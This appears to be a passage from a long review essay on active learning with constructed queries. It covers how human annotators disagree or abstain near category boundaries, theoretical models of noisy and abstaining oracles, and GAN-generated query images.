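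In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty students whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and asked them again in a later session. The students agreed about clear cases, for example that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not. On intermediate items, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with one another and often contradicted their own earlier answers. They changed their minds on 22% of the intermediate items and less than 3% of the clearest ones, according to a textbook passage quoted in the essay *Concepts Don't Work That Way*. The low rate for clear items rules out general carelessness as the explanation.

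A reversal rate of 22% is still far below the 50% that guessing would produce. If every intermediate item were alike and the two answers were independent, this rate would mean that a person gives their usual answer about 87% of the time. Asking the same person several times would therefore often reveal their usual answer, but it would not settle disagreements between people whose usual answers differ.

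Borderline items are also common. The open textbook page *Nature of Categories* describes a study of them by the psychologist James Hampton. People only just counted sinks as kitchen utensils and only just excluded sponges. They barely accepted seaweed as a vegetable and barely rejected tomatoes. Hampton found that the number of people who accepted an item changed gradually from one item to the next, with no gap between members and non-members.

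Some of the disagreement comes from people being unfamiliar with an item, rather than from vague categories. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data and found that people were more likely to say an item belonged to a category the more typical it was, along a curve like that of a blurred threshold. Some items departed from the curve, partly because people were unfamiliar with them. Somebody else could tell these people what the item is, but more information about bookends wouldn't help someone who knows exactly what a bookend is and still can't decide whether it is furniture.

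### Questions without a single correct answer

People may also disagree because they apply the same word differently. Verheyen and Storms (2013), in *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, give the example of whether hiking is a sport. Two people may both judge this by how strenuous hiking is, but disagree about how strenuous a sport has to be. Verheyen and Storms call this vagueness. They call it ambiguity when people use different criteria.

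In one study, researchers fitted a statistical model to people's decisions about which items belonged to eight everyday categories. They found groups of people who emphasised different attributes of a category and so regarded different items as likely members. Within each group, some people were readier than others to say yes. This study isolates the third cause, the lack of a single correct answer. Each person may be competent and consistent, yet there is no common boundary for the learner to find. A bisecting learner that sends successive queries to different people could receive answers based on different boundaries and end up at a point that nobody would defend.

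Letting people decline to answer relies on their knowing which of their answers are unreliable. Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012), in *The Rumsfeld Effect*, tested whether people were more consistent over time when they could answer "don't know". They were for factual knowledge, but not for conceptual knowledge or for questions about their own identity. People may well know that they have forgotten a capital city, but when they judge whether something belongs to a category, the line between "yes" and "don't know" may be as unstable as the line between "yes" and "no". The questions concerned knowledge rather than images, so the result is a reason to be cautious about abstention in image labelling, but it doesn't measure how well abstention works there.

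### Realistic digits on the boundary

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, came close to repeating the digit study with realistic images. They wanted to study how perception differs from person to person, not to reduce the number of labels needed. But to find images that people would see differently, they constructed digits on the boundaries of artificial neural networks (ANNs), which is also where a learner would generate its queries.

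The researchers made their images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps and had been trained on real handwritten digits. In one version, the program nudged the picture at each step towards an image that a single classifier would rate as equally likely to be either of two digits, such as a 3 or a 7. In the other, it nudged the picture towards an image that two classifiers would confidently label differently. In a separate experiment, the researchers had asked people whether images were digits at all. They trained a model to predict those answers, then used it to steer the image generation and to discard images that looked too little like digits.

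This procedure removes much of the first cause and keeps the second, so the study mainly isolates the effect of the boundary. The study also allows a rough comparison with images made without the diffusion model. Wei and colleagues report that earlier methods often produced unrecognisable images, which people classified almost at random. For close to four in five images made with the diffusion model, at least 80% of the answers were one of the two intended digits. People still disagreed about many of these images, but they were choosing between particular digits instead of guessing.

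The main experiment collected 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images. About half of the images drew nearly unanimous answers, even though the researchers had built them to sit on a classifier's boundary. The classifiers' boundaries evidently differed from people's. For one classifier, a small version of the standard image network VGG, the correlation between its uncertainty about an image and the spread of people's answers was only 0.08. Many images that the network was uncertain about were clear digits to people, or vice versa.

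The share of unanimous images is probably too high, because each image received only about six answers. If one person in ten would disagree about an image, six people will still all give the same answer more than half the time. Participants also had to choose a digit from 0 to 9 and couldn't say that the image showed none of them. The researchers excluded 154 of their 400 recruits for poor results on check questions, so ordinary online annotators would probably have been less consistent than these figures suggest.

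The success rate varied greatly between pairs of digits. Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if the two intended digits together received at least 80% of the answers and each received at least 10%. More than 35% of the images met this standard for 1 and 7, for 1 and 2, and for 4 and 9. Fewer than 3% did for 1 and 8, for 2 and 9, and for 7 and 8. There seem to be many realistic shapes between a 4 and a 9 that people could read either way, and very few between a 1 and an 8. Asking people about the boundary between two categories is therefore much harder for some pairs than for others, even within a single task.

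The choice of classifier also mattered. When the researchers pitted two classifiers against each other, people chose the digit intended for VGG nearly 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for a multilayer perceptron, a simpler network. The two were almost equally accurate on real digits, at 98.2% and 98.3%, so high accuracy on real data does not show that a learner's constructed queries will make sense to people.

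Wei and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on people's answers, and VGG's correlation with human uncertainty rose from 0.08 to 0.74. They did not use this to run an active learner, but the result suggests that one would run out of easy, useful questions. At the start, people could easily label many of the inputs the learner was uncertain about. As it learned from their answers, its uncertainty would move towards the inputs that people find uncertain too.

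Some of the disagreement was also stable. Further training on each person's own answers improved predictions of that person's choices by about 5%, and helped for 241 of the 246 people. Random slips would not be predictable in this way, so individuals must differ to some extent in where they draw the line between digits. In a follow-up with 18 people, the researchers used such personal models to construct images on which two particular people should disagree. When the pair did split between the intended digits, they split in the predicted direction about 12% more often than with the earlier images.

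### What an unreliable answer is worth

The loss from unreliable answers can be calculated. Suppose a learner has chosen its query so well that it considers both answers equally likely. A perfectly reliable answer then carries one bit of information, enough to halve the possibilities. If the annotator is right with probability p, the answer carries

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

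H(p) is the uncertainty that remains because the annotator might be wrong. An answer provides about 0.71 bits of information at p = 0.95, 0.28 bits at 0.8, and only 0.03 bits at 0.6. It therefore takes about 25 answers from an annotator who is right 60% of the time to provide as much information as one answer from someone who is right 95% of the time.

A query close to the boundary can therefore be less informative than one the learner can nearly answer for itself. Suppose the learner has no idea how to label a borderline image, and the annotator labels it correctly 60% of the time. For a clearer image, the learner is already 90% sure of the label and the annotator is right 99% of the time. The borderline image would be the better query if the annotator were perfect. With these error rates, however, the annotator's label provides 0.03 bits of information for the borderline image and about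 0.41 bits for the clearer one, or 14 times as much. A learner that scores queries only by its own uncertainty would still choose the borderline image.

Bisection runs into this difficulty because its queries tend to get closer to the boundary as it proceeds. Suppose a learner asks five questions in a row and the annotator is right with probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.65 and 0.55. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five answers are right is about 24%. Even a learner that took these probabilities into account would get at most 1.6 bits from the answers, compared with a maximum of five if the annotator made no errors. About 1.2 of those bits come from the first two answers, and less than a tenth of a bit comes from the last two together.

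How much this matters depends on how precise the learner needs to be. The first three answers are all right 68% of the time, and three right answers narrow a cut-off to an eighth of the original range. A mistake in the fifth answer moves the estimate only slightly. A learner that needs only a rough position can stop early. Baum's algorithm could not, because it needed precise crossing points and so depended on the late answers, which carry almost no information.

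### Asking again and asking other people

Repeating a question does not correct a persistent error. Someone who always reads a certain shape as a 9 will still read it as a 9 the tenth time. If the answers contradict each other, the learner can at least tell that the input is doubtful, but a persistent error looks the same as reliable knowledge.

Other people can correct a persistent error only if they don't share it. If five annotators each mislabel 30% of images independently, three or more of them will be wrong about the same image 16% of the time, so a majority vote roughly halves the error rate. Fifteen annotators would reduce it to 5%. But if all the annotators mislabel the same 30% of images, the error rate stays at 30% however many people the learner asks.

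Voting can even make labels less accurate. Suppose each person is wrong 5% of the time on half of the images, which are easy, and 55% of the time on the other half, which are misleading. The average error rate is again 30%. A vote among five people nearly eliminates errors on the easy images but raises the error rate on the misleading ones to 59%, so the overall rate stays at about 30%. With a very large panel, the overall rate would approach 50%, because the panel would get nearly all the misleading images wrong. A learner that constructs queries near the boundary may be collecting misleading images.

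These calculations assume that each image has a correct label. For a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 that nobody wrote, the vote only shows which reading is more popular, and a larger panel only measures that popularity more precisely.

An alternative is to keep the whole spread of answers. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected 511,400 judgements on 10,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, about 51 per photograph. All the photographs were real, so none of the disagreement came from synthesis. People make too few errors on sharp photographs to reveal much, so the researchers chose a collection with a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels and some examples close to the category boundaries. The study thus isolates the difficulty of borderline inputs. Unlike a constructed digit, though, a blurred photograph of a cat still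 shows a cat, so people who call it a dog are wrong, even if the picture doesn't contain enough detail for them to know it.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on the full distribution of people's answers for each photograph and compared them with networks trained on a single label. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on similar photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the set that differed most from the training data. So disagreement between people can teach a learner what a single label leaves out, such as which categories resemble each other. However, the networks needed dozens of answers per image, and a learner that constructs its own queries is supposed to need only a few.

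## Can a learner succeed when people are unsure or wrong near the boundary?

Theorists have proved that a learner can cope with wrong answers, and even with an oracle that hardly ever answers, as long as the failures follow some rule. These rules differ a good deal, and some fit people better than others. Such results are still needed, because even Wang and Dughmi's 2026 guarantee depends on perfect answers. It involves about 800 labels, and an annotator who is right 99% of the time would get them all right about once in 3,000 attempts.

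### Errors that change when the learner asks again

Errors are easiest to deal with when they vary from one answer to the next. Sakakibara (1991), in *On learning from queries and counterexamples in the presence of noise*, assumed that each answer has some chance of being wrong, independently of the others, even when the learner repeats a question. A learner using any algorithm can then repeat each query and take the majority answer. If it asked each of Wang and Dughmi's 800 queries five times, there would be about a 99% chance that every majority answer was right.

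The number of repetitions needed rises steeply with the error rate. If the annotator in the high-low game is wrong 20% of the time, asking each question 15 times reduces the chance of a wrong majority to 0.4%, so ten steps of bisection need 150 answers. If the annotator is wrong 40% of the time, the same reliability takes about 160 repetitions per step, or 1,600 answers for the ten steps.

Majority votes also waste information. At an error rate of 20%, each answer carries 0.28 bits, so about 36 answers should be enough to supply the ten bits that bisection needs. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) describes a method that keeps the number of answers within a constant factor of the minimum. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the paper, the boundary passes through the origin, so the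 learner only has to find its tilt.

In two dimensions, the tilt is an angle. The learner starts by treating all angles as equally likely and picks a query that splits the probability in half. With an error rate of 20%, the learner multiplies the probability of every angle the answer supports by 1.6 and that of every other angle by 0.4. Later answers can therefore undo a mistake, whereas plain bisection would discard the unsupported half for good. For more dimensions, the learner finds the best direction in the plane of the first two axes, treats it as a single axis, combines it with the third, and so on. This turns a d-dimensional problem into d − 1 two-dimensional problems.

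In simulations with 1,000 dimensions and an error rate of 20%, the method's estimate was about a thousand times more accurate than a majority-vote version's, for the same number of queries. Chen and colleagues used only artificial data, and they intended the method for automated science and for probing deployed classifiers. Their learner has to know the error rate, which must be the same for every input, but people err more often close to the boundary. The learner's later queries also tend to resemble one another, so if an annotator misreads them all in the same way, the learner will become more and more confident in the wrong angle.

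### Questions the oracle will never answer

Asking again doesn't help if the annotator doesn't know the answer. Angluin and Slonim, in *Randomly Fallible Teachers* (1994), give the example of a program learning to recognise verbs. The program asks whether "running" is a verb in the sentence "Tom is running back for his school football team". Tom may be running back to the pitch or playing as a running back, and the annotator can't tell which without more context.

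In their model, the oracle abstains on a randomly chosen set of inputs, fixed in advance, however often the learner asks about them. All its other answers are correct. The learner may also make an equivalence query, in which it proposes a complete rule and receives a counterexample if the rule is wrong. Few annotators could check a complete rule, but a stream of real examples can also supply counterexamples. The learner predicts each label before seeing it, and every wrong prediction is a counterexample.

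The learner has to learn rules of the form "A and B, or C", where each letter stands for a feature that an input either has or lacks. Such a rule is called a monotone DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula, and each alternative in it, such as "A and B", is called a term. "Monotone" means that the rule never requires a feature to be absent, so adding features to a positive input can't make it negative.

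With a perfect oracle, the learner can find a term by removing features from a positive input. Suppose it starts with A, B, D and E. It can remove D and E and still get a positive label, but removing A or B makes the label negative, so "A and B" is a term. If the oracle abstains on the input that has only A and B, the learner can remove D but then can't tell whether E belongs to the term.

Angluin and Slonim's learner gets past such gaps by removing several features at once. If every term that fits the current input is more than d removals away, at least 2^(d+1) − 2 of the inputs within d removals must be positive. The learner misses the term only if the oracle abstains on all of them. If the oracle abstains on half of all inputs, the chance of this is 1 in 4 for d = 1, 1 in 64 for d = 2 and 1 in 16,384 for d = 3. Over a whole search, the risk is at most twice as high. The learner then adds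 all the nearby candidates to its rule and deletes the false ones when counterexamples expose them.

If the oracle abstains on up to half of the inputs, the expected number of queries grows no faster than mn² for a rule with m terms and n features. Equivalence queries alone would not be enough, because no algorithm can learn every such rule from them in polynomial time. *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher that Almost Does Not Answer Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Eiron, 2002) gives an algorithm that works even when the oracle abstains far more often. According to the conference version of the paper, its expected number of queries grows like (mn/(1 − p))², where p is the probability of abstention. If the oracle answers only one question in a hundred, this bound is 10,000 times as high as for an oracle that always answers. *Learning k-term DNF Formulas with an Incomplete Oracle* (Goldman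 and Mathias) extended the model to rules that can require a feature to be absent, provided that the number of terms is fixed.

Persistent wrong answers are harder to detect than abstentions, but a learner can check them against related questions. For example, if "A and B" is a term, every input that has A, B and something else must also be positive. Several negative answers among those inputs would suggest the oracle was wrong about A and B. Angluin and colleagues describe work by Dana Ron and Ronitt Rubinfeld that uses related queries this way to learn finite automata, which are simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and accept or reject it. Ron and Rubinfeld's method tolerates a high rate of persistent errors if the errors are random.

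All these methods need the oracle's failures to be scattered. A learner can work around a missing answer if the oracle can answer questions about neighbouring inputs, but the neighbours of a blurred image are also blurred. Angluin and Slonim recognised that a teacher might well be less certain near the boundary of a concept, and gave handwriting as an example. They modelled failures as random because a general model of the boundary was hard to define and probably harder to work with.

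### Abstentions that make sense together

Michael Frazier and colleagues (1994) proposed a teacher whose ignorance is consistent, as Angluin and colleagues explain. If the teacher's answers so far imply the label of another input, the teacher can't say "I don't know" about that input. For example, a teacher of monotone rules who says that A and B are enough for a positive label must also label an input with A, B and C positive.

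We can think of this teacher as accepting several definitions at once and answering yes or no only when they agree. Suppose one definition of "cup" allows a vessel to be up to 1.3 times as wide as it is high, and another allows up to 1.5 times. The teacher says yes up to 1.3, no above 1.5, and "I don't know" in between. The learner has to reproduce all three answers. Here it can find each edge by bisection, which takes about twice as many queries as finding a single cut-off.

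Under this assumption, efficient learners exist for several kinds of rule, including decision trees and finite automata, when the teacher combines a fixed number of such rules. The zone of ignorance can be wide, because only the complexity of the definitions matters, not the number of inputs they disagree about. But its edges must stay fixed, and Hampton and colleagues' results on "don't know" answers suggest that an annotator's edges may move while the learner is searching for them.

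### A limited number of bad answers

Angluin and colleagues assume nothing about the pattern of the oracle's failures. An adversary makes the oracle fail on whichever inputs will do the most damage. The failures are persistent, and only their number is limited.

In the first model, the oracle can abstain but never gives a wrong answer. For a monotone rule with a single term, the learner needs at most nℓ + n + 1 queries, where n is the number of features and ℓ the number of abstentions. With 20 features, the learner needs at most 21 queries if the oracle always answers and at most 221 if it abstains ten times. An adversary that chooses when the oracle abstains can force any learner to ask at least 189 other queries with 21 abstentions, and at least 1,139 with 211.

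The learner succeeds in this model if its final rule correctly labels every input on which the oracle would not abstain. It can give the other inputs any label. Angluin and colleagues justify this with the digit study, arguing that if a person can't tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter how the learner classifies it. This goal is sensible if nobody will ever need the blur's label.

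Wrong answers are at least as hard to handle as abstentions, because a learner that tolerates wrong answers can replace each "I don't know" with an arbitrary label. Angluin and colleagues also constructed a class of rules for which wrong answers are much harder to handle, but they also give polynomial-time methods for learning monotone DNF formulas, decision trees and finite automata from an oracle that sometimes answers wrongly. To the learner, a rule plus a few wrong answers looks the same as a slightly different rule with a few exceptions. The answers to equivalence queries are still correct, so a counterexample that contradicts an earlier answer shows that the earlier answer was wrong.

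The running time of these methods may grow with the number of failures, so the guarantee is weak for a learner like Baum's, which keeps searching near the boundary. With 1,000 abstentions and 256 features, even the bound for a single term would exceed 256,000 queries. The theory limits the number of bad answers, but the evidence about people mainly shows where they occur.

### Reliable except near the boundary

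*Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries* (Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, 1997) models an oracle that may give wrong answers or say "don't care" within some distance r of the boundary, but answers correctly everywhere else. The model assumes that real examples never fall inside this unreliable zone, so the learner's final rule may label points there either way. This matches an optimistic reading of the digit study, in which people struggle to label blurs between a 5 and a 7 but nobody writes such blurs.

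The main result is an algorithm for learning the intersection of two halfspaces, which extends Baum's algorithm for planes through the origin. For example, in two dimensions, suppose an input (x, y) is positive if both coordinates are at least 0. The learner has some labelled real examples but doesn't know where the two boundary lines are.

No single straight line separates this quarter of the plane from the rest, so the learner combines two filters, and an input must pass both to count as positive. One is a straight line, such as x + y = 4. It removes the negative example (−1, −3) but not (−1, 6), whose coordinates add up to 5. The other is a curve based on products of the coordinates, here xy = 0. It removes (−1, 6), whose product is negative, but not (−1, −3), whose product is positive. The learner therefore has to assign each negative example to a filter that can remove it, and the algorithm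 uses its marks to do this.

The learner decides which examples to mark by reflecting each negative example through a positive one, say (2, 2), and querying the result. Reflection turns (x, y) into (4 − x, 4 − y), the point equally far from (2, 2) on the opposite side.

- The negative example (−1, −3) reflects to (5, 7), which is positive, so the learner marks it for removal by the line.
- The negative example (−1, 6) reflects to (5, −2), which is negative, so the learner leaves it unmarked for removal by the curve.

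If the reflection is positive, neither original coordinate is above 4. Since the example is negative, at least one coordinate is below 0, so the two add up to less than 4 and the example lies below the line. If the reflection is negative, one original coordinate is above 4. The other must then be below 0, so their product is negative and the curve can remove the example.

The learner can find both filters by linear programming. For the line, it looks for weights that put the positive examples on one side and the marked ones on the other. For the curve, it does the same with the positive and unmarked examples, after adding x², xy and y² as inputs.

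The choice of centre matters because a positive example at (1, 1) would fall on the wrong side of x + y = 4. The centre (2, 2) works if no other positive example has a smaller product xy, since two positive numbers whose product is at least 4 add up to at least 4. The learner can't calculate this product without knowing the boundaries, but it can try each positive example as the centre until it has both filters. With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, that could take 10,000 queries. As with Baum's networks, the queries make a hard computation manageable but don't reduce the number of labels needed.

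The method also tolerates wrong answers in the unreliable zone, because they affect only examples that either filter can remove. Suppose r is 0.5. The negative example (−1, 4.3) reflects to (5, −0.3), which is negative but so close to the boundary that the oracle may call it positive, causing the learner to mark the example wrongly. This does no harm, because −1 and 4.3 add up to 3.3 and the line removes the example anyway. Likewise, (−1, 3.8) reflects to (5, 0.2), which the oracle may wrongly call negative, but the curve can deal with this example because the product of its coordinates is −3.8.

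This depends on real examples staying out of the zone. A negative example at (−0.1, 4.3) would reflect to (4.1, −0.3), and a wrong answer would again lead the learner to mark the example. The example's coordinates sum to 4.2, so the line would not remove it.

Reflection avoids one problem of bisection, since it doesn't steer queries towards the boundary, but people may still be unable to recognise the reflected image. Suppose one image shows a 5 and another a 7, and every pixel is either 0 (white) or 1 (black). Reflecting the 7 through the 5 doubles each pixel of the 5 and subtracts the matching pixel of the 7. Pixels that are black only in the 5 become 2, and those that are black only in the 7 become −1. A screen can't show either value. If the program rounds them to the nearest possible shade, the result is the original 5, whichever 7 it started with, so every negative example would get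 a mark. If the program instead rescales the shades to fit the screen, the annotator sees a 5 with a pale 7 cut out of a grey background. That image may be mathematically far from the boundary, yet the model assumes that people can label it without error.

The assumption about real data is also doubtful, since real handwriting includes ambiguous digits. Even if only 1% of real examples fall in the unreliable zone, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a sample of 1,000 almost certainly does. A few wrong labels among these examples can leave the linear programming problem without a solution. Blum and colleagues' model suits categories separated by a real gap, where the only unclear cases are the ones a learner constructs.

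### Using abstentions to locate the boundary

If people abstain more often near the boundary, their abstentions help to show where it is. *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2016) presents an algorithm that uses this information. To find a cut-off between 0 and 1, the learner repeatedly queries the points a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the remaining range. It counts the labels and abstentions at each point, and stops querying those points as soon as either count shows a statistically significant difference.

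Suppose the cut-off is 0.3 and the chance that the oracle answers a query is the square root of the query's distance from the cut-off. The oracle then answers about 45% of queries at 0.5 and 67% of those at 0.75. After enough queries, the learner can conclude from these rates, without using any labels, that the cut-off is closer to 0.5 than to 0.75 and discard everything above 0.75. Each step reduces the range by a quarter.

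Yan and colleagues compare two oracles whose answers get worse at the same rate as the inputs approach the boundary. One guesses at random where the other abstains. If the chance of a proper answer is proportional to the distance from the boundary, the number of queries needed to reach an error of ε grows like 1/ε² with the guessing oracle and 1/ε with the abstaining one. For an error of 0.01, this is 10,000 queries compared with 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Because a guess can mislead the learner in a way that an abstention can't, an annotator who admits to not knowing is far more useful than one who must choose.

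The advantage disappears if the abstention rate is the same everywhere near the boundary. If people abstain on 68% of all inputs between 0.2 and 0.4, their abstentions don't show where in that range the cut-off lies, and the learner has to rely on the labels. Nobody has to tell the learner in advance which case applies, because it tests both labels and abstentions as it runs.

The method also requires people to abstain equally often at equal distances on either side of the boundary, which they may not do. An annotator screening for a disease might abstain on many healthy-looking cases and few sick-looking ones, so that abstentions peak well inside the healthy range. A learner that followed these abstentions would put the cut-off in the wrong place. The answers must also be independent when the learner queries the same point repeatedly. Asking a different person each time would help, but if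 their cut-offs differ, the combined abstention rates would not match any one person's.

High dimensions are a further obstacle. For a curved boundary in d dimensions, the learner solves a separate cut-off problem at each point of a grid. This multiplies the number of queries by about ε^(−(d−1)/γ), where ε is the permitted error and γ measures the smoothness of the boundary. With γ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the factor is about 3 in two dimensions and more than 10^127 for images with 256 pixels.

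A learner can make more modest use of abstentions by avoiding questions that the annotator probably won't answer. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) proposes an algorithm that estimates the unknown abstention rate as it learns and factors it into the score it uses to choose queries. Suppose a learner is completely undecided about an input, but the annotator abstains on such inputs 90% of the time. The query yields 0.1 bits of information on average. If the learner is 80% sure of another input's label and the annotator abstains on inputs like that only 20% of the time, that query yields 0.58 bits on average. The study's algorithms did better than random choice and ordinary active learning at various abstention rates, though they chose among existing examples rather than generating new ones.

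### Annotators who make up their minds

An annotator may also abstain at first and answer later. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Vartanian and colleagues, 2016) describes someone labelling web pages as being about basketball or not. She has no trouble until she reaches a page selling basketball jerseys. After seeing several such pages, she may suddenly decide how to treat all pages about basketball clothing. Todd Kulesza and colleagues had seen people do this in earlier experiments with several kinds of web page.

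In the model, the annotator can't yet label one region of the inputs. Each new example from that region gives her a probability β of reaching a decision, after which she labels the whole region correctly. Waiting for her decision adds at most (3/β) ln(4/δ) queries to the guarantee, where δ is the permitted chance of failure, on top of the queries needed to learn the known region and the complete rule. With δ at 0.05, that is about 26 extra queries if β is 0.5, and about 260 if β is 0.05.

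Whether the learner has to wait depends on where the unknown region lies. Huang and colleagues simulated a cut-off at 0.5 with a permitted error of 0.05. When the annotator initially could not label inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, the number of extra queries rose almost in proportion to 1/β. When the unknown region was between 0.7 and 0.9, β made no difference, because the learner soon no longer needed labels there.

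The same pattern appeared with real handwritten digits and a simulated annotator. The learner had to distinguish 5s from all other digits. When the annotator at first couldn't label 3s, which resemble 5s, and decisions came slowly, active learning needed as many labels as random choice. At the lowest values of β, neither method reached the target error of 4% within 13,000 queries. When the difficult digit was 1, active learning remained much better than random choice at every value of β.

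Huang and colleagues suggest that a learner could speed up such decisions by showing a screenful of similar examples without asking for labels. That makes sense for jerseys, where the annotator is deciding what "about basketball" should include. It wouldn't help with a blurred digit, because similar examples can't supply information missing from the image. She might consistently call every even blend a 5, but the learner would then be learning her convention. Decisions in the model are also permanent and correct. But two annotators could settle the jersey question in opposite ways, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may come to doubt their earlier labels.

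### Asking which of two inputs is closer

A learner can have people choose which of two images looks more like a 7, instead of having them decide whether a single image is a 7. Comparisons avoid disagreements about where to draw the line. People who disagree about how strenuous a sport has to be may still agree that hiking is more of a sport than croquet. Comparisons don't help if one person ranks activities by effort and another by competition.

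Comparisons can also give a pool-based learner the advantage that otherwise requires constructed inputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 points on a circle, finding the one point that might be positive could take nearly 1,000 labels. If the annotator can also say which of two points is further towards the positive side, the learner needs only about eleven questions, all about real data. It first compares two opposite points on the circle. The one further towards the positive side must be closer to the point that lies furthest in that direction, so the learner can rule out half the circle. Comparing the two ends of the remaining half leaves a quarter, and after about ten comparisons only one point remains. The learner then asks for that point's label. If it is negative, all the others are negative too.

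The gain follows from the algebra of flat boundaries. Suppose the learner's target gives each input x a score w · x, a weighted sum of its features, and x is positive if the score exceeds some threshold. Input x beats input y in a comparison if w · x > w · y, which is the same as w · (x − y) > 0. The answer is therefore the label that the difference x − y would have if the boundary had the same tilt but passed through the origin. Subtracting one digit from another produces an image that nobody could read, but the annotator can give the same information by comparing the two original digits. Chen and colleagues' method needs this kind of answer, so a learner could in principle use comparisons to find the tilt and then a few labels to find the threshold.

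To do this, the learner needs pairs that differ in the right direction. A pool of real images may not contain any, and constructing them could again produce unrecognisable inputs. Changing a real image very slightly would keep it readable, but the annotator might not see the difference.

Comparisons are also difficult when two inputs are nearly tied. The last comparison on the circle is between two neighbouring points with almost the same score, just as bisection ends with inputs close to the boundary. A learner has more freedom to avoid near-ties, since the two inputs may both be clear members of the category. Annotators could recognise two neat 7s immediately and still give unreliable answers about which is the better 7.

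## Can generative models produce image queries that people can label?

Abstentions and comparisons make better use of what people can see, but they don't make a blurred image easier to recognise. Lang and Baum's algorithm averaged pixels, which rarely produces anything that looks like handwriting. From 2017 onwards, several groups instead limited the learner's search to images that a generative model can make. A generative model is a program that has learnt from real images to produce new ones like them. People could recognise many of the resulting queries but still struggled with a good share of them, and several later methods avoid asking people about generated images.

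### Searching among plausible images

A generative model turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. The set of all possible codes is the latent space. Much of the work on image queries uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random codes into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these from real images. Training adjusts the generator until the discriminator can no longer reliably tell them apart.

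An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 brightness values, and almost every combination of values looks like noise. A generator that takes 100 numbers as input can produce only a small fraction of these combinations. If training has gone well, most of the images it produces look like digits.

Suppose one number in a generator's input code controls the gap at the top of a digit, so that the generator draws a 4 when the gap is open and a 9 when it is closed. Averaging the pixels of the 4 and the 9 puts a faint bar across the gap, whereas averaging their codes produces a digit with a half-closed gap, which somebody could have written in a hurry. People can recognise it as a digit, although they may not agree on which one.

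Zhu and Bento were the first to use a GAN for such queries. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which draws a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest labelled examples on each side. It gives an image x the score w · φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the image's list of features and the weights w and b come from training. The score is zero on the boundary. To find an image the classifier is unsure about, the learner looks for the code z that minimises

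|w · φ(G(z)) + b|,

where G(z) is the image that the generator makes from z. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the generator once on unlabelled images.
2. Train the classifier on a few labelled examples.
3. Start from random codes and adjust each one by gradient descent, in small steps that bring the score closer to zero.
4. Turn the finished codes into images and ask a person to label them.
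5. Retrain the classifier with the new labels and go back to step 3.

A pool-based learner would have to score every image in the pool to find the most uncertain one, while the search through codes takes the same time however many unlabelled images there are.

### Digits, cars and horses

Zhu and Bento tested the method on 5s and 7s, the same two digits Angluin and colleagues used to illustrate a typical blur. The generator and the classifier both learned from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When tested on USPS, a collection of digits from American mail, a classifier trained with 350 labels beat one trained on the fully labelled MNIST set, which scored 70.44%.

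That result is impressive, but the change of data source made ordinary training easier to beat. In a related comparison, ordinary training scored 67.87% on the postal digits with 250 randomly chosen MNIST images and only 72.00% with 5,000, so adding MNIST labels evidently did little to improve accuracy on the postal digits. Generated queries reached 76.42% with 250 labels. A method that first learned better features from unlabelled images scored slightly higher, at 78.08%, but needed 5,000 labels. Zhu and Bento describe this comparison as preliminary.

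When the test digits also came from MNIST, accuracy fell after about 100 labels. Zhu and Bento suspected that the queries had become too similar. A pool-based learner eventually uses up the examples near its decision boundary and has to look elsewhere, but a generator can keep making near-copies indefinitely. They suggested adding a reward for variety to the search.

Mayer and Timofte (2018), in *Adversarial Sampling for Active Learning*, give a different explanation. They repeated the experiment with a newer kind of GAN that produced better images, starting from 50 labels and adding ten at a time. Accuracy at first rose well above the level reached by random choice, but after about 350 labels it fell back towards that level. They blame the labels, because by then it was very difficult to tell which digit many of the images showed.

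Either or both explanations could be right. Near-copies would make further labels useless, and a training set crowded with them could also misplace the boundary. Unreliable labels would misplace it too. Still, if the two experiments were otherwise similar, a better generator evidently helped, since the learner got more than three times as far before its accuracy fell.

Generated photographs were harder to label. Zhu and Bento's annotators could not confidently identify most of the generated cats and dogs, so the researchers switched to cars and horses, which look less alike. Mayer and Timofte also found cars and horses hard to label reliably, even with what was then a state-of-the-art GAN, and accuracy was clearly worse than with random real photographs. They stopped at 400 labels because the work was tedious and the trend was clear. *A comprehensive survey on deep active learning in medical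 image analysis* (2023) similarly describes many of Zhu and Bento's samples as low in quality and impossible to assign to a class.

### What happens when people skip the unclear images

For cars and horses, Zhu and Bento's annotators labelled only the images they could distinguish. This keeps guesses out of the training data, but it can introduce other biases.

The classes can become unbalanced when people can identify some kinds of generated image more easily than others. If people can identify 80% of the generated horses but only 40% of the generated cars, two-thirds of the labelled images will be horses, even if the generator makes equal numbers of each. The generator may also make more images of one class than another. When Mayer and Timofte used the older type of GAN that Zhu and Bento had used, they ended up with almost three times as many 7s as 5s, probably because the GAN generated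 7s more often.

Skipping can also move the boundary. On a scale from 0 to 1, for example, images might turn from cars into horses at 0.3. If people label cars up to 0.28 but recognise horses only from 0.5, a support vector machine will put its boundary halfway between, at 0.39, and label horses between 0.3 and 0.39 as cars. Lopsided abstentions in disease screening carry the same danger, but here the learner doesn't record where people declined to answer.

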